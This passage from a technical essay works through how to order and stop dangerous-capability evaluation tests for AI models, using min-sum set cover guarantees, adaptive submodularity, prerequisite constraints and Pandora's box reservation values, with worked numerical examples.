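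Improving an order by swapping neighbouring tests also becomes unreliable when results are correlated. Suppose there are ten tests of equal cost and ten equally likely scenarios. Tests 1 to 9 each trigger only in the scenario with their own number, and test 10 triggers in every scenario except the ninth. In the order 1 to 10, the expected cost is 5.5 tests, and no swap of two neighbours lowers it. Swapping tests 9 and 10 doesn't help because, by the time evaluators reach them, each can trigger in only one of the two remaining scenarios. Moving test 10 to the front, with test 9 second, lowers the expected cost to 1.1 tests. The conditional rule produces this order directly.

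### Whether to drop a test that seems redundant

Q costs 1.6 units on average when it comes last, and according to the joint model it can never add anything there. Whether to drop it depends on why the joint model rules out a trigger. If Q uses the same tasks as P with a higher threshold, an AI model that doesn't reach P's threshold can't reach Q's, so evaluators can drop Q.

If the ten scenarios are the results of ten past models, the evidence is much weaker. Only four of those models triggered neither P nor R, and none of the four triggered Q. Laplace's rule then gives the next such model a 1/6 probability of triggering Q. Q costs 4 units, so it is worth running if missing a trigger would cost more than 24. In a dangerous-capability suite, a missed trigger would usually cost more than that, so a planner should normally keep Q and run it last.

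Running Q also checks the joint model. If Q triggers after P and R have not, the evaluators have found a danger and learned that the table of scenarios is wrong.

Evaluators who always stop when P triggers never learn whether Q would have triggered too, so they collect no new data for the joint model on how the two results are related. Babu and colleagues faced the same problem with database records, which their system discards as soon as one check fails. To solve it, they run all the remaining checks on a small random share of the discarded records. They keep only recent results, because the correlations change over time, but enough of them for reliable estimates.

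An evaluation team could likewise finish the suite for a random share of the models that have already triggered a test. In the ten-scenario example, running Q for a quarter of the models that trigger P would add 0.25 × 0.40 × 4 = 0.4 units per model. If evaluators instead continue only when a result looks interesting, their estimate of the correlation will be biased. Even with random selection, the estimate will improve slowly because there are only a few new models a year.

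### The four-test suite with correlated results

In the strong/weak model for tests A to D, each result without a trigger makes it more likely that the model under test is weak. The conditional ratios below assume that the cyber range (B) doesn't depend on the short cyber test (A).

| Test | At the start | After no trigger on B | After no trigger on B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short cyber skills test | 80 | 160 | 230 |
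| B: cyber range | 25 | | |
| C: autonomous research tasks | 60 | 109 | |
| D: human uplift trial | 200 | 240 | 256 |

The order is B, C, A, D, the same as for independent results, and none of the other 23 orders is cheaper. Its expected cost is higher, though:

10 + 0.60 × 12 + 0.534 × 4 + 0.525 × 60 = 50.82

The expected cost was 46.48 with independent results. Almost all of the increase under correlation comes from the uplift trial, which evaluators reach 52.5% of the time instead of 45.6%. A developer that assumed independent results would still choose the right order but would budget too little money.

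A's ratio starts at less than half of D's, but by the time one of them has to run next, A's is 230 and D's is 256. The gap narrows because A is nearly useless on a weak model, while D still has a 20% chance of triggering. Running D before A would raise the expected cost by only 0.06, so a slightly stronger correlation would change the best order.

Evaluators could first run a preliminary test of general ability at dangerous tasks to learn whether the model is strong or weak, then choose an order. For a strong model, the best order is still B, C, A, D, at an expected cost of 24.39. For a weak model, it is B, D, C, A, at 75.46. The average is 49.93, which is 0.89 less than without this information. A perfect preliminary test is therefore worth at most 0.89 units here, less than a quarter of the cost of the cheapest test in the suite, and an imperfect one is worth less.

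This figure assumes that the evaluators run all four tests before they clear a model. If they also skipped A for weak models, which never trigger it in this joint model, the saving would rise to 2.30. But that assumes weak models have exactly zero probability of triggering A, which is rarely a safe assumption.

### The guarantee of four times the best cost

The conditional ratio rule is greedy, meaning it takes the best-looking next step without planning further ahead. It found the best order in both examples, but it doesn't always do so. Under an OR or AND rule with yes-or-no results, its expected cost is guaranteed to be at most four times that of the best order, however the results are correlated.

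Database researchers brought the guarantee to test ordering. Babu and colleagues studied "pipelined filters", a series of checks on a stream of records such as internet traffic. The system discards a record at the first filter it fails, so starting with fast filters that discard many records saves time. A record corresponds to a scenario in the joint model, and discarding it corresponds to a decisive result. Filters are often correlated, since traffic that comes through one router may rarely come through another. *The Pipelined Set Cover Problem* (Munagala, Babu and colleagues, 2005) proves the factor of 4 for correlated filters.

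Their problem generalises min-sum set cover, which Feige, Lovász and Tetali introduced in *Approximating Min-sum Set Cover* (2002). Each set covers some elements, and the goal is to order the sets to minimise the average time until an element is covered. In a test suite, each test is a set that covers the scenarios in which it triggers. The factor of 4 was already implicit in work from 1998 on a graph-colouring problem, but Feige and colleagues found a much simpler proof.

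The proof is easiest to follow when all tests cost the same. Scenarios without any trigger cost the same in every order, so they can be left out. Let Rᵢ be the number of scenarios still without a trigger before step i of the greedy order, and Xᵢ the number that get their first trigger at that step. Each step runs one test in every remaining scenario, so the total number of tests is R₁ + R₂ + …. The Rᵢ tests of each step can be divided equally among the Xᵢ scenarios that it settles, giving each a share of Rᵢ/Xᵢ. In the ten-scenario example, six scenarios have a trigger. Test P settles four of them with a share of 6/4 = 1.5 each, and test R settles the other two with a share of 2/2 = 1 each. The shares add up to 8, the same as counting one test for each of the first four scenarios and two for each of the other two.

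The greedy rule chose the test that settles the most of the Rᵢ remaining scenarios. That test settles Xᵢ of them, so no other test can settle more. Even the best order can therefore settle at most half of them in Rᵢ/(2Xᵢ) steps, which is half the price Rᵢ/Xᵢ, so at least half remain unsettled.

The totals can be compared using two bar charts, each with one bar per scenario. The bar heights are the greedy prices in the first chart and the waiting times under the best order in the second. The first chart fits inside the second when shrunk to half its height and half its width, so its original area is at most four times that of the second.

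Greedy orders can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Feige and colleagues describe a family of difficult cases, one of which has 12 tests of equal cost and 85 scenarios. Four of the tests trigger in 36, 36, 9 and 4 scenarios, with no overlap, and together cover all 85. The other eight trigger in 36, 18, 9, 6, 4, 4, 4 and 4 scenarios, and also cover all 85 without overlap. At each step, the next of the eight settles at least as many remaining scenarios as any of the four. If ties are broken in favor of the eight, the greedy rule runs all of them, for a total of 227 tests over the 85 scenarios. Running the four instead takes 151 tests, so the greedy order takes about 50% more.

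The ratio grows very slowly with the number of tests in these cases, and the greedy order costs three times as much as the better one only at about 20,000 tests. The guaranteed limit is also below 4 for suites of realistic size. Babu and colleagues give a limit of 2.35 for 20 filters and 2.61 for 100, and the greedy order was usually the best in their experiments.

The guarantee is even stronger when many models trigger none of the tests. In the four-test suite, about 40% of models trigger none and cost 86 to test in any order, which accounts for 34.66 of the greedy order's expected cost of 50.82. The factor of 4 applies only to the remaining 16.16, so no order could have an expected cost below 34.66 + 16.16/4 = 38.70. A planner would therefore know, without comparing any other orders, that the greedy order costs at most 31% more than the best one.

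Feige and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee a factor below 4 for every suite unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. A planner can still find the best order for a small suite.

*A 4.509-Approximation Algorithm for Generalized Min Sum Set Cover* (Bhangale and Zhang, 2026) gives a related result for policies under which each scenario needs a given number of triggers before testing stops, and all tests cost the same. Its method uses linear programming instead of the greedy rule and finds an order that costs at most 4.509 times as much as the best fixed order. It is still unknown whether an efficient method can lower this factor to 4.

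All these guarantees assume that the joint model is correct, though moderate errors only weaken them. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) shows that if errors in the joint model distort the estimated benefit of each test by at most a factor α, the guarantee becomes 4α. For example, if every scenario's probability is off by at most 20% in either direction, α is at most 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, and the guarantee weakens from 4 to 6. The guarantee does not hold if the joint model leaves out a scenario that can happen. Ünlüyurt's list of problems for future research includes finding a practical way to describe the dependence between tests.

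### When an adaptive order beats a fixed one

The conditional ratio rule updates the joint model after each result. Under a pure OR or AND rule, the planner can make all these updates in advance, because testing continues under only one pattern of results. So an adaptive order can't beat the best fixed order, however strong the correlation.

The argument depends on recording only whether each test triggered. A score contains more information, and the best next test may be different after a near miss than after a score near zero. In the four-test suite, the best orders for strong and weak models both begin with B. If the score on B showed whether a model was strong or weak, evaluators could run C next for a strong model and D next for a weak one. They would save the same 0.89 units as with a perfect preliminary test, without having to run one.

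Rules that mix AND and OR can also favour an adaptive order, even when the results are independent. Ünlüyurt reports how much more the best fixed order can cost than the best adaptive order when all n tests cost the same and each has a 50% chance of a positive result. If the rule is an OR of AND groups and each test appears only once, the ratio of their expected costs can grow in proportion to log n. If tests may appear in several groups, the ratio can grow at least as fast as n/log n, which is nearly as fast as n.

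### Finding the full capability profile

A developer that has to design safeguards may want a full capability profile, which records whether the model would trigger each test. Testing then continues whether or not the model triggers a test, and the best next test may depend on the result. Because results are correlated, evaluators can infer some of them without running the tests.

The ten-scenario example has four possible profiles: P and Q trigger (30%), only P triggers (10%), only R triggers (20%), or nothing triggers (40%). The best plan starts with P. If P triggers, R can't, so the evaluators run Q next. If P doesn't trigger, Q can't either, so they run R. They always learn the full profile from two tests, at a cost of 8. The best fixed order, which the evaluators follow until they know the profile, costs 8.8 on average. The evaluators need Q here whenever P triggers, although it was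 redundant under the OR rule.

The saving can be much larger in a long series of tests. Suppose a suite contains seven tasks of increasing difficulty, a model that passes one task always passes every easier one, and the eight possible levels are equally likely. Evaluators can start with the middle task and then move up or down, halving the range each time. They find the level in three tests, while the best fixed order takes 4.4 on average. With 127 tasks, halving the range takes seven tests, while the best fixed order takes about 64 on average. Golovin and Krause make the same comparison between binary search and working through a list. But real models aren't this orderly. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on the laboratory protocol questions that experts found harder, so a plan like this should include a few checks outside the expected range.

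Golovin and Krause give a general greedy rule for adaptive plans. The planner first chooses a measure of progress, f, which increases as results come in. If ψ stands for the results so far, let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected increase in f from running test e next. The rule is to run the test with the highest

Δ(e | ψ) / c(e)

where c(e) is the test's cost. For a capability profile, f can be the total probability of the profiles that the results have ruled out. If a is the probability of the remaining profiles in which a test triggers, and b the probability of those in which it doesn't, the expected increase is 2ab/(a + b). In the ten-scenario example, this gives 0.48 for P, 0.42 for Q and 0.32 for R, so P goes first. For a given total, the increase is largest when a and b are equal, so for the series of seven tasks the greedy rule reproduces the binary search.

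The rule has a guarantee if f is "adaptive submodular", which means that the expected benefit of a test never increases as more results come in:

Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the results in ψ and possibly more

This is a form of diminishing returns, and Golovin and Krause prove that the probability of ruled-out profiles has this property. They originally claimed that the expected cost of reaching a target value of f was at most 1 + ln(Q/η) times that of the best plan, where Q is the target and η is the smallest amount by which a plan can fall short of it. In 2017, other researchers found an error in the proof, and the corrected bound used the square of that factor.

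*Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) has since proved a limit of 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) under slightly narrower assumptions that still cover most applications. For eight equally likely profiles, Q/η is 7, because a plan has to rule out seven of them and each useful result rules out at least one. The guarantee is then a factor of 11.8, although the greedy rule finds the best plan for the seven tasks. This guarantee is too loose for budgeting, but it shows that there is a limit to how badly the greedy rule can do as the suite grows.

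Al-Thani and colleagues also consider planners who want to avoid an occasional very high cost. Suppose one plan costs 1 unit in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 1,000 units in the other, while a second plan always costs 10. The first has a much lower expected cost, about 2, but its average squared cost is about 1,000, compared with 100 for the second. They prove that the same greedy rule also keeps the average squared cost within 27(1 + ln(Q/η))² times the lowest possible, so a planner can use one method to limit both expected cost and average squared cost.

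Diminishing returns can fail to hold if the planner measures progress differently. Suppose f is the number of triggers found, and two tests always give the same result, with an even chance of a trigger. Before testing, each test has an expected benefit of 0.5. If one triggers, the other is certain to, so its expected benefit rises to 1. A planner maximising the number of triggers would run the second test next, even though its result is already known and adds nothing to the profile.

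Some tests are useful only in combination. Golovin and Krause describe "treasure hunts" in which a group of results reveals where the valuable item is, but no single result does. A greedy rule assigns no benefit to starting such a group, and they show that without adaptive submodularity, no efficient method can guarantee an approximation factor much below the number of tests. The same problem could arise in an evaluation if one test only identifies the settings under which another is informative. The planner can then treat the two as a single test with their combined cost, so that the ratio of benefit to cost reflects what they reveal together.

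## Solving for correlation and prerequisites together

In the four-test suite, the short cyber test (A) has to run before the cyber range (B), and the strong/weak model makes all the results correlated. The conditional ratio rule accounts for the correlation, but it compares only the tests that are ready to start. At the beginning those are A, C and D, with ratios of 80, 60 and 200, so C goes first. The rule produces the order C, A, B, D, with an expected cost of 54.37, while the best order, A, B, C, D, costs 52.00. For a suite this small, a planner can easily calculate the best order exactly instead of using a rule of thumb.

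### The exact recursion

When results are correlated, the only change to the recursion for independent tests is that the probability of continuing depends on which tests have already run. Under an OR rule, the planner needs to know only which tests those are, because none of them can have given a trigger and their order doesn't affect the joint model's next prediction.

Let F(S) be the lowest expected cost of finishing when the tests in S have run without a decisive result. Then

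F(S) = the smallest value of cᵢ + P(i is not decisive | nothing in S was decisive) × F(S with i)

where i can be any remaining test whose prerequisites are all in S, and F is zero once every test has run. The same formula works for an AND rule.

The joint model gives Q(S), the probability that no test in S is decisive. The conditional probability in the formula is Q(S with i) ÷ Q(S). In the strong/weak model, the planner multiplies the no-trigger probabilities for a strong model, does the same for a weak one, and averages the two products to get Q. With a table of scenarios, Q is the share of scenarios in which no test in S triggers.

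Twenty tests have about a million possible sets, which give about 10.5 million combinations of a set and a next test. A computer can work through these in seconds. Thirty tests have more than a billion sets, and memory becomes the problem. Prerequisites can make the ratio rule give a poor order, but they can also sharply reduce the number of sets. Twenty tests in four separate chains of five have only 6⁴ = 1,296 permitted sets, and forty tests in eight such chains have about 1.7 million.

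Rostami and colleagues were able to handle large suites partly because they found a new way to manage memory. But some of their shortcuts compare ratios that stay fixed throughout testing, so a planner can't simply reuse those shortcuts when results are correlated. Agnetis and colleagues offer another exact method for independent tests with prerequisites. They write the problem as a mixed-integer programme, a standard form that general optimisation software can solve.

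### The four-test suite, worked backwards

Four tests give 16 possible sets of completed tests, and the arrow from A to B rules out four of them. The table gives the lowest cost of finishing from each of the other 12 except the full set, where no tests remain.

| Tests run without a trigger | Best next test | Expected cost of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | D | 60.00 |
| A, B, D | C | 12.00 |
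| A, C, D | B | 10.00 |
| A, B | C | 65.82 |
| A, C | B | 50.94 |
| A, D | B | 17.90 |
| C, D | A | 13.68 |
| A | B | 50.53 |
| C | A | 52.97 |
| D | A | 21.13 |
| None | A | 52.00 |

The row for A and B shows how the calculation works. The probability of no trigger is 0.585 on A or B, and 0.5247 on A, B or C. If C runs next, testing continues to D with probability 0.5247/0.585 = 0.897, so the expected cost of finishing is 12 + 0.897 × 60 = 65.82. If D runs next, it is 69.05. In the last row, the expected costs of starting with A, C or D are 52.00, 54.37 and 74.79.

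Without the prerequisite, the best order costs 50.82 units per model, so the prerequisite adds 1.18 units, almost the same as the 1.22 it adds when the results are independent. Under an AND rule, the best order is still A, C, B, D, so the prerequisite again adds nothing. The expected cost of that order is now 5.59.

### Decisions that need a count or a full profile

If a policy requires two triggers, testing continues after the first one, and the set of completed tests no longer determines their results. The planner must then also record the number of triggers and, if results are correlated, which test triggered. In the strong/weak model, a trigger on A raises B's trigger probability from 0.40 to 0.70, because only a strong model can trigger A, while a trigger on D raises it only to 0.50.

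For twenty tests, this takes the number of states from about 1 million to about 11.5 million, which is still manageable. A full capability profile can need up to 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion, because each test may have not been run, been run and triggered, or been run and not triggered. With twelve tests, the maximum is only 531,441. A planner who wants an exact plan for a full profile should therefore group related tests until about a dozen items remain, or accept an approximate plan.

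### Approximate methods for larger suites

The block-by-block method from Happach and colleagues is still guaranteed to cost at most four times the lowest possible cost when results are correlated, because their proof doesn't assume independence. The proof does assume that running two groups together costs no more than the sum of their separate costs, and that combining any two permitted sets gives another permitted set. Both assumptions hold for an OR suite with prerequisites.

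The guarantee requires finding the best block at every step, which is the difficult part. A natural shortcut is to judge each test together with its unfinished prerequisites. This works in the four-test suite because it puts A and B first. Together they cost 13.5 on average and have a 41.5% chance of a trigger, for a cost-to-probability ratio of 32.5.

The shortcut can fail when several tests share a prerequisite. Suppose an isolation check costs 12 and lets evaluators run three tests that cost 1 each, and each test triggers in a different 20% of scenarios. A fourth test, X, costs 10, needs no check and triggers in another 20%. The check and any one of the three tests cost 13 for a 20% chance of a trigger, a cost-to-chance ratio of 65, so X looks better at 50. But the check and all three tests cost 15 for a 60% chance, a ratio of 25. Starting with X costs 21.4 on average, while starting with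 the check costs 18.4.

*Precedence-Constrained Min Sum Set Cover* (McClintock, Mestre and Wirth, 2017) limits this kind of loss for tests of equal cost. *Precedence-Constrained Decision Trees and Coverings* (Szyfelbein and Dereniowski, 2026) describes the method as comparing the whole suite with each test and its prerequisites. Suppose the best block contains k of the m tests. At least one of those k tests, together with its prerequisites, covers at least 1/k of the scenarios that the block covers and needs no more tests than the block, so choosing it loses at most a factor of k. The whole suite covers everything the block does but uses m tests instead of k, so choosing it loses at most a factor of m/k. Choosing the better candidate therefore loses at most the smaller of k and m/k, which is never more than √m.

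Together with the factor of 4, this gives the 4√m guarantee that *Approximation Algorithms and LP Relaxations for Scheduling Problems* (2020) attributes to them. For twenty tests, the guarantee is a factor of 17.9, only slightly better than no guarantee, since even the worst order runs at most twenty times as many tests as the best one.

How good a guarantee an efficient method can give depends on the shape of the prerequisite graph. If each test leads directly to at most one other, McClintock and colleagues' method can find the best block exactly, and the factor of 4 still holds. If each test has at most one direct prerequisite, there is a fast exact method for independent results, but correlation makes the problem much harder. *Min-Sum Set Cover on Parallel Machines* (2026), which also covers tests that run at the same time, gives a method for these graphs whose guaranteed factor grows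 with the logarithm of the number of tests. It also proves that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can do much better.

### Decision trees with prerequisites

Szyfelbein and Dereniowski study the harder task of finding a full profile. They assume n equally likely profiles and m tests of equal cost. Every result is correct and rules out the profiles that don't fit it. Testing continues until one profile remains, and the aim is to minimise either the average or the worst-case number of tests. They found no earlier work on this problem with prerequisites, although it comes up in medicine, where a patient may need a blood test before a biopsy.

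Without prerequisites, the usual approach is to run the most informative test next, but prerequisites may make that test unavailable. Their method instead looks for a short, permitted sequence of tests that will probably rule out a good share of the profiles. A test covers a profile if the result that profile would produce leaves at most three-quarters of the profiles. The method finds a cheap sequence that covers about a quarter of the profiles and follows it until a result shrinks the list of possible profiles by a fixed fraction, then starts again on the shorter list. The number of rounds grows only with log n, which accounts for one logarithm in each guarantee.

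The table shows how the guarantees grow, leaving out constant factors.

| Prerequisites | Worst-case number of tests | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Each test leads directly to at most one other | log n | log n |
| Each test has at most one direct prerequisite | log² n | log² n |
| Any graph without loops | √m × log n | √m × (log n)^1.5 |

For the middle row, they prove that no efficient method can do much better than log² n in the worst case, again under a standard assumption. For general graphs, they show that an efficient method can't guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than about m^(1/12), or n^(1/6) in terms of the number of profiles. (Some of their theorems print the two exponents the wrong way round, but the proof gives them in this form.)

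The result for general graphs depends on the "planted dense subgraph" conjecture, which says that no fast method can reliably tell whether a large random network contains a hidden, unusually dense cluster. The proof turns each point in the network into a group of preparatory tests, and each link into an informative test that needs the preparation for both its ends. Making a cheap plan requires finding a small group of points with many links between them, so that a little preparation makes many informative tests available. This is the problem of the shared isolation check on a much larger scale.

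These results matter little for a suite of twenty tests. With 1,000 possible profiles, √m × (log n)^1.5 is about 81, using natural logarithms, but no sensible plan runs more than twenty tests. Ignoring constant factors, the guarantee becomes informative only above about 330 tests. The hardness result also has little practical effect, since m^(1/12) is 1.28 for twenty tests and only 3.16 for a million. Both results describe how the problem grows, so they aren't a reason to avoid an exact calculation for a small suite.

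The assumptions also fit dangerous-capability tests poorly. Unequal costs are the easiest problem to fix. A planner can replace a test that costs 12 with a chain of twelve tests that cost 1 each, where only the last gives a result. Szyfelbein and Dereniowski use this device in one of their proofs. But the four-test suite would then have 86 tests, which weakens any guarantee that depends on m. Szyfelbein and Dereniowski don't know whether their method for the average number of tests can be adapted to profiles with unequal probabilities. The assumption that results are correct is the most serious problem, because a single missed capability would rule out the true profile, and the plan can't bring it back.

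They also leave open whether a greedy rule, which picks the most informative test after accounting for prerequisites, is guaranteed to perform well. A planner can still use the rule when a suite is too large for an exact calculation, but should compare the resulting order with a few alternatives.

### Keeping an order that works across the estimates

An exact calculation is only as good as its inputs, and the correlation is usually the least certain of them. Ünlüyurt suggests robust optimisation, which looks for plans that hold up when costs and probabilities are uncertain, as a direction for future research on sequential testing. Until there is more of it, a planner can use a simple routine:

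1. Find the best order for the original estimates.
2. Move each trigger probability and each doubtful cost to both ends of its range, one at a time, and find the best order again. Do the same with no correlation and with a stronger one.
3. Calculate the cost of every order found in this way in every case.
4. Keep the order whose largest percentage loss, compared with the best order for each case, is smallest.

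For twenty tests, varying every cost and probability takes a little over eighty calculations and fewer than a billion steps, so computing time is no reason to skip this analysis.

The table applies the routine to five invented cases for the four-test suite. With the stronger correlation, the trigger probabilities for strong and weak models are 0.78 and 0.02 for B, 0.39 and 0.01 for C, and 0.50 and 0.10 for D. The fourth case uses 0.18 and 0.02 for B.

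| Case | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, C | C, A, B, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 52.00 | 53.89 | 54.37 |
| No correlation | 47.70 | 52.49 | 50.16 |
| Stronger correlation | 53.30 | 54.73 | 55.62 |
| B triggers 10% of the time instead of 40% | 66.35 | 72.40 | 65.43 |
| D costs 20 instead of 60 | 31.01 | 30.49 | 33.38 |

The order A, B, C, D is best in three cases. It costs 1.4% more than the best order when B rarely triggers and 1.7% more when the uplift trial (D) is cheap. The other two orders each cost over 9% more than the best order in at least one case, so the planner should keep A, B, C, D.

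Changing one estimate at a time can miss errors that occur together. If B rarely triggers and D is cheap, the best order becomes C, D, A, B, at a cost of 35.91, and A, B, C, D costs 5.8% more. Even with this sixth case included, no other permitted order has a smaller maximum loss than A, B, C, D. The planner should add such a combination whenever the same mistake could cause both errors. For example, evaluators who based both estimates on the same outdated trial might overestimate how hard it will be to recruit participants and how capable the model is.

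## Searching for the most severe result

So far, each test has either given a trigger or not, but evaluators often also want to know how severe a result they can get from a model. Someone testing a model's cyberattack capability might start with ordinary prompts, then try better tools, a larger token budget or extra training. These ways of getting a model to show what it can do are called elicitation methods. They can make a large difference to the result, as in Barnett and Thiergart's example of GPT-4 Turbo and its new supporting software. Every method costs something, but the decision may depend only on the strongest demonstration.

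Weitzman (1979) solved this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, where Pandora has several closed boxes, each with a known opening cost and an unknown reward. She can stop at any time and keep the best reward she has found. In a test suite, each box is a test and the reward is the severity of its result. The aim is to maximise the expected severity of the worst finding minus the expected cost of the tests.

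### The reservation value

Suppose the evaluators already have a finding of severity z. Another test improves on it only if its result, X, is more severe, and the improvement is then X − z. The reservation value of a test with cost c is the z at which the expected improvement just pays for the test:

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where E means the expected value. If the results are independent, the best plan is:

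1. Run the test with the highest reservation value.
2. Stop once the best finding is at least as severe as the reservation value of every remaining test.

Finding nothing counts as zero, so a test with a negative reservation value never runs.

In an invented example, test U finds a result of severity 100 with probability 0.2, and test V finds one of severity 60 with probability 0.5. Otherwise, each test finds nothing. Each costs 10, in the same units as severity.

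U: 0.2 × (100 − z) = 10, so z = 50

V: 0.5 × (60 − z) = 10, so z = 40

The evaluators therefore run U first. If it finds 100, they stop, because 100 is above V's reservation value. If it finds nothing, they run V. The expected net value is 0.2 × (100 − 10) + 0.8 × (0.5 × 60 − 20) = 26.

| Plan | Expected net value |
|---|---|
| U first, then V if U finds nothing | 26 |
| V first, then U if V finds nothing | 25 |
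| Always both | 24 |
| V only | 20 |
| U only | 10 |

On its own, V is worth twice as much as U, but U still goes first. Weitzman's own example is surprising in the same way. One technology costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The other costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 or nothing otherwise. With interest at 10% per period, the first is worth 55.5 alone and the second 19.7, yet starting with the second is slightly better, at 56.3 against 55.9. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains, for a version of this example, that a searcher who opens the safer box first will open the riskier one next whatever the first contained, so the first result doesn't help with that choice.

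For a test with only one possible finding, of severity R and probability p, the formula simplifies to z = R − c/p. If R is the same for every test, the test with the lowest c/p has the highest reservation value, as in the ratio rule. The ratio rule alone would put V first, because V's ratio is 20 and U's is 50, but U goes first because its finding is more severe.

A test's possible results below its reservation value don't affect the order. Suppose V finds severity 30 whenever it doesn't find 60. This makes V's average result much higher, but its reservation value is still 40, so U still goes first. Starting with U nets 38, compared with 37 for starting with V. Evaluators who started with V would still run U after a result of 30, because U's reservation value is 50.

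Weitzman concludes that options with a small chance of a very valuable result deserve early investigation. A test that costs 10 and has a 10% chance of finding severity 300 has the same expected severity as V, but its reservation value is 200. Planners therefore need to estimate the probabilities of rare, extreme results with particular care.

### Why the rule works

Boodaghians, Lazos and colleagues (2020), in *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints*, summarise a newer proof by Kleinberg and others. It caps each finding at the test's reservation value, so U's 100 becomes 50 and V's 60 becomes 40. By definition, a test's cost equals the expected severity above its cap. A planner can therefore treat the tests as free, provided the evaluators give up any severity above the cap on every test they run. No plan can then do better than the expected value of the highest capped finding:

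0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 40 = 26

A plan reaches this limit if, like Weitzman's rule, it always ends with the highest capped finding and never passes over a finding that exceeds its cap.

The same argument explains the losses of the other two plans that use both tests. Both U and V would find something in 10% of cases. In those cases, evaluators who start with V stop with a capped value of 40 instead of 50, an average loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1 over all cases. Evaluators who always run both tests keep U's finding but give up the 20 by which V's finding exceeds its cap, an average loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2.

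The proof depends on independence, because the expected severity above a test's cap must be the same whatever the earlier tests found.

### Putting severity and cost on one scale

The formula subtracts costs from severities, so the planner has to decide how much a point of severity is worth. In the example, one point was worth one unit of cost. Other exchange rates change the plan:

| Cost units per severity point | Reservation value of U | Reservation value of V | Best plan |
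|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −20 | −2 | Run neither |
| 0.4 | −10 | 4 | V only |
| 0.6 | 10 | 16 | V, then U if V finds nothing |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | U, then V if U finds nothing |
| 2 | 150 | 100 | U, then V if U finds nothing |

The order of these two tests changes at a rate of 0.75, so a planner who is confident that the true rate is higher doesn't need a more exact figure to order them.

Equal steps in a severity score also have to represent equal differences in value. Anthropic's chemistry specialists rated a model's help from 0 to 4, but going from 3 to 4 may matter more or less than going from 0 to 1. If it matters ten times as much, tests with a small chance of a 4 should move up the list. The developer could set the scale by estimating how much harm it could prevent by knowing about each finding before release.

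The value of a finding may also stop rising at some level. If every finding of 60 or more leads to the same safeguards, U's 100 is worth no more than V's 60. U's reservation value then falls to 10, and the planner runs V first. Under a policy with a single threshold, results are therefore yes-or-no again, and the ratio rule applies.

The stopping rule only identifies when more testing is no longer worthwhile. If evaluators start with V, find 60 and stop, there is still a 20% chance that they would have found 100 with U. They should therefore report that the model can reach *at least* 60.

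### Prerequisites and shared set-up costs

Suppose U needs a new set of tools that costs 3 to build and reveals nothing by itself. Judged alone, building the tools is a pure loss, so a planner who applied Weitzman's rule to the tests that are ready to start would run V and never get to U. That plan nets 20. The planner should instead calculate a reservation value for the whole chain:

0.2 × (100 − z) = 3 + 10, so z = 35

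This is below V's 40, so the evaluators run V first and build the tools only if V finds nothing. This plan nets 23.5, compared with 23 for starting with the tools. If the tools had cost less than 2, the evaluators would have started with the chain.

Boodaghians and colleagues generalise this calculation. The reservation value of the first test in a chain is the severity at which evaluators are indifferent between stopping and continuing optimally along the chain. Some stretches of a chain then act like a single large box. Once evaluators start such a stretch, they either stop testing altogether partway through or finish it before switching to another chain. These stretches resemble the blocks for pass/fail tests with prerequisites.

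The method also works when the prerequisites form a tree. The planner starts with the tests that nothing else depends on and works back towards the root. It merges branches where they meet into one list in decreasing order of reservation value, then calculates the value of the test that leads to them. Boodaghians and colleagues prove that the resulting plan is optimal for independent results and that a computer can find it quickly. The planner fixes the order in advance, and only the stopping point depends on the results.

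A tree can also represent a shared set-up. *Pandora's Problem with Combinatorial Cost* (Berger, Ezra and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, restated here with larger numbers, in which two tests share a set-up costing 10. Each test has a one-third chance of finding severity 20 and costs nothing more. Neither test is worth the set-up alone, because its expected severity is 6.7. Together they have a 5/9 chance of finding 20, for an expected net value of 1.1. Charging the full set-up to each test would make both reservation values negative, so the planner makes the set-up the root of a small tree.

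Costs can overlap in more complicated ways, for example when each test needs several set-ups and shares each with different tests. Berger and colleagues prove that a fixed order is still optimal if the extra cost of adding a test never rises as evaluators run more of the other tests. But finding that order is much harder, and for large suites, even deciding whether any plan is worth its cost can take an impractical number of calculations.

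The best order may have to be adaptive when there is more than one way to unlock a test. The example below adapts one from Boodaghians and colleagues.

| Test | Cost | Result | Can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 50 or nothing, with equal chances | At once |
| L | 20 | Always 40 | At once |
| M | 21 | 60 or nothing, with equal chances | At once |
| N | 0 | 120 or nothing, with equal chances | After L or M |

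K is free, so it goes first. If K finds nothing, running L is the best way to unlock N, because L is certain to find 40, which is useful if N also finds nothing. Running L nets 60, compared with 59 for M. If K finds 50, L's 40 adds nothing, while M could still find something higher. M then nets 66.5 and L nets 65, so no single order is best in both cases.

For graphs like this, where a test can start once *any one* of its prerequisites is done, Boodaghians and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal plan is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a net value of at least 99.97% of the best plan's expected severity minus the best plan's cost. This holds even if no test has more than three possible prerequisites.

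In most suites, a test has to wait for *all* its prerequisites. Finding the exact best plan for these suites is also NP-hard, because ordering pass/fail tests is the special case in which every finding is equally severe and worth far more than the testing costs. A small suite is still manageable if results are independent, because the planner only needs to track which tests have run and the most severe finding so far. Twenty tests with five possible severities give about five million combinations.

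### When the results are correlated

Different elicitation methods for one capability are unlikely to give independent results, because they will all fail if the model lacks it. Suppose U and V look for the same capability, and there is a 50% chance that the model has it. If it does, V always finds 60 and U finds 100 with probability 0.4. If it doesn't, neither finds anything. The overall probabilities are still 0.5 for V and 0.2 for U, but V should now go first.

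If V finds nothing, the evaluators know U will too, so they stop. If V finds 60, U's chance of success rises to 0.4 and its reservation value to 75, so they continue. This plan nets 23, while starting with U nets 20. If the results were independent, the evaluators would stop after V succeeded and continue after it failed.

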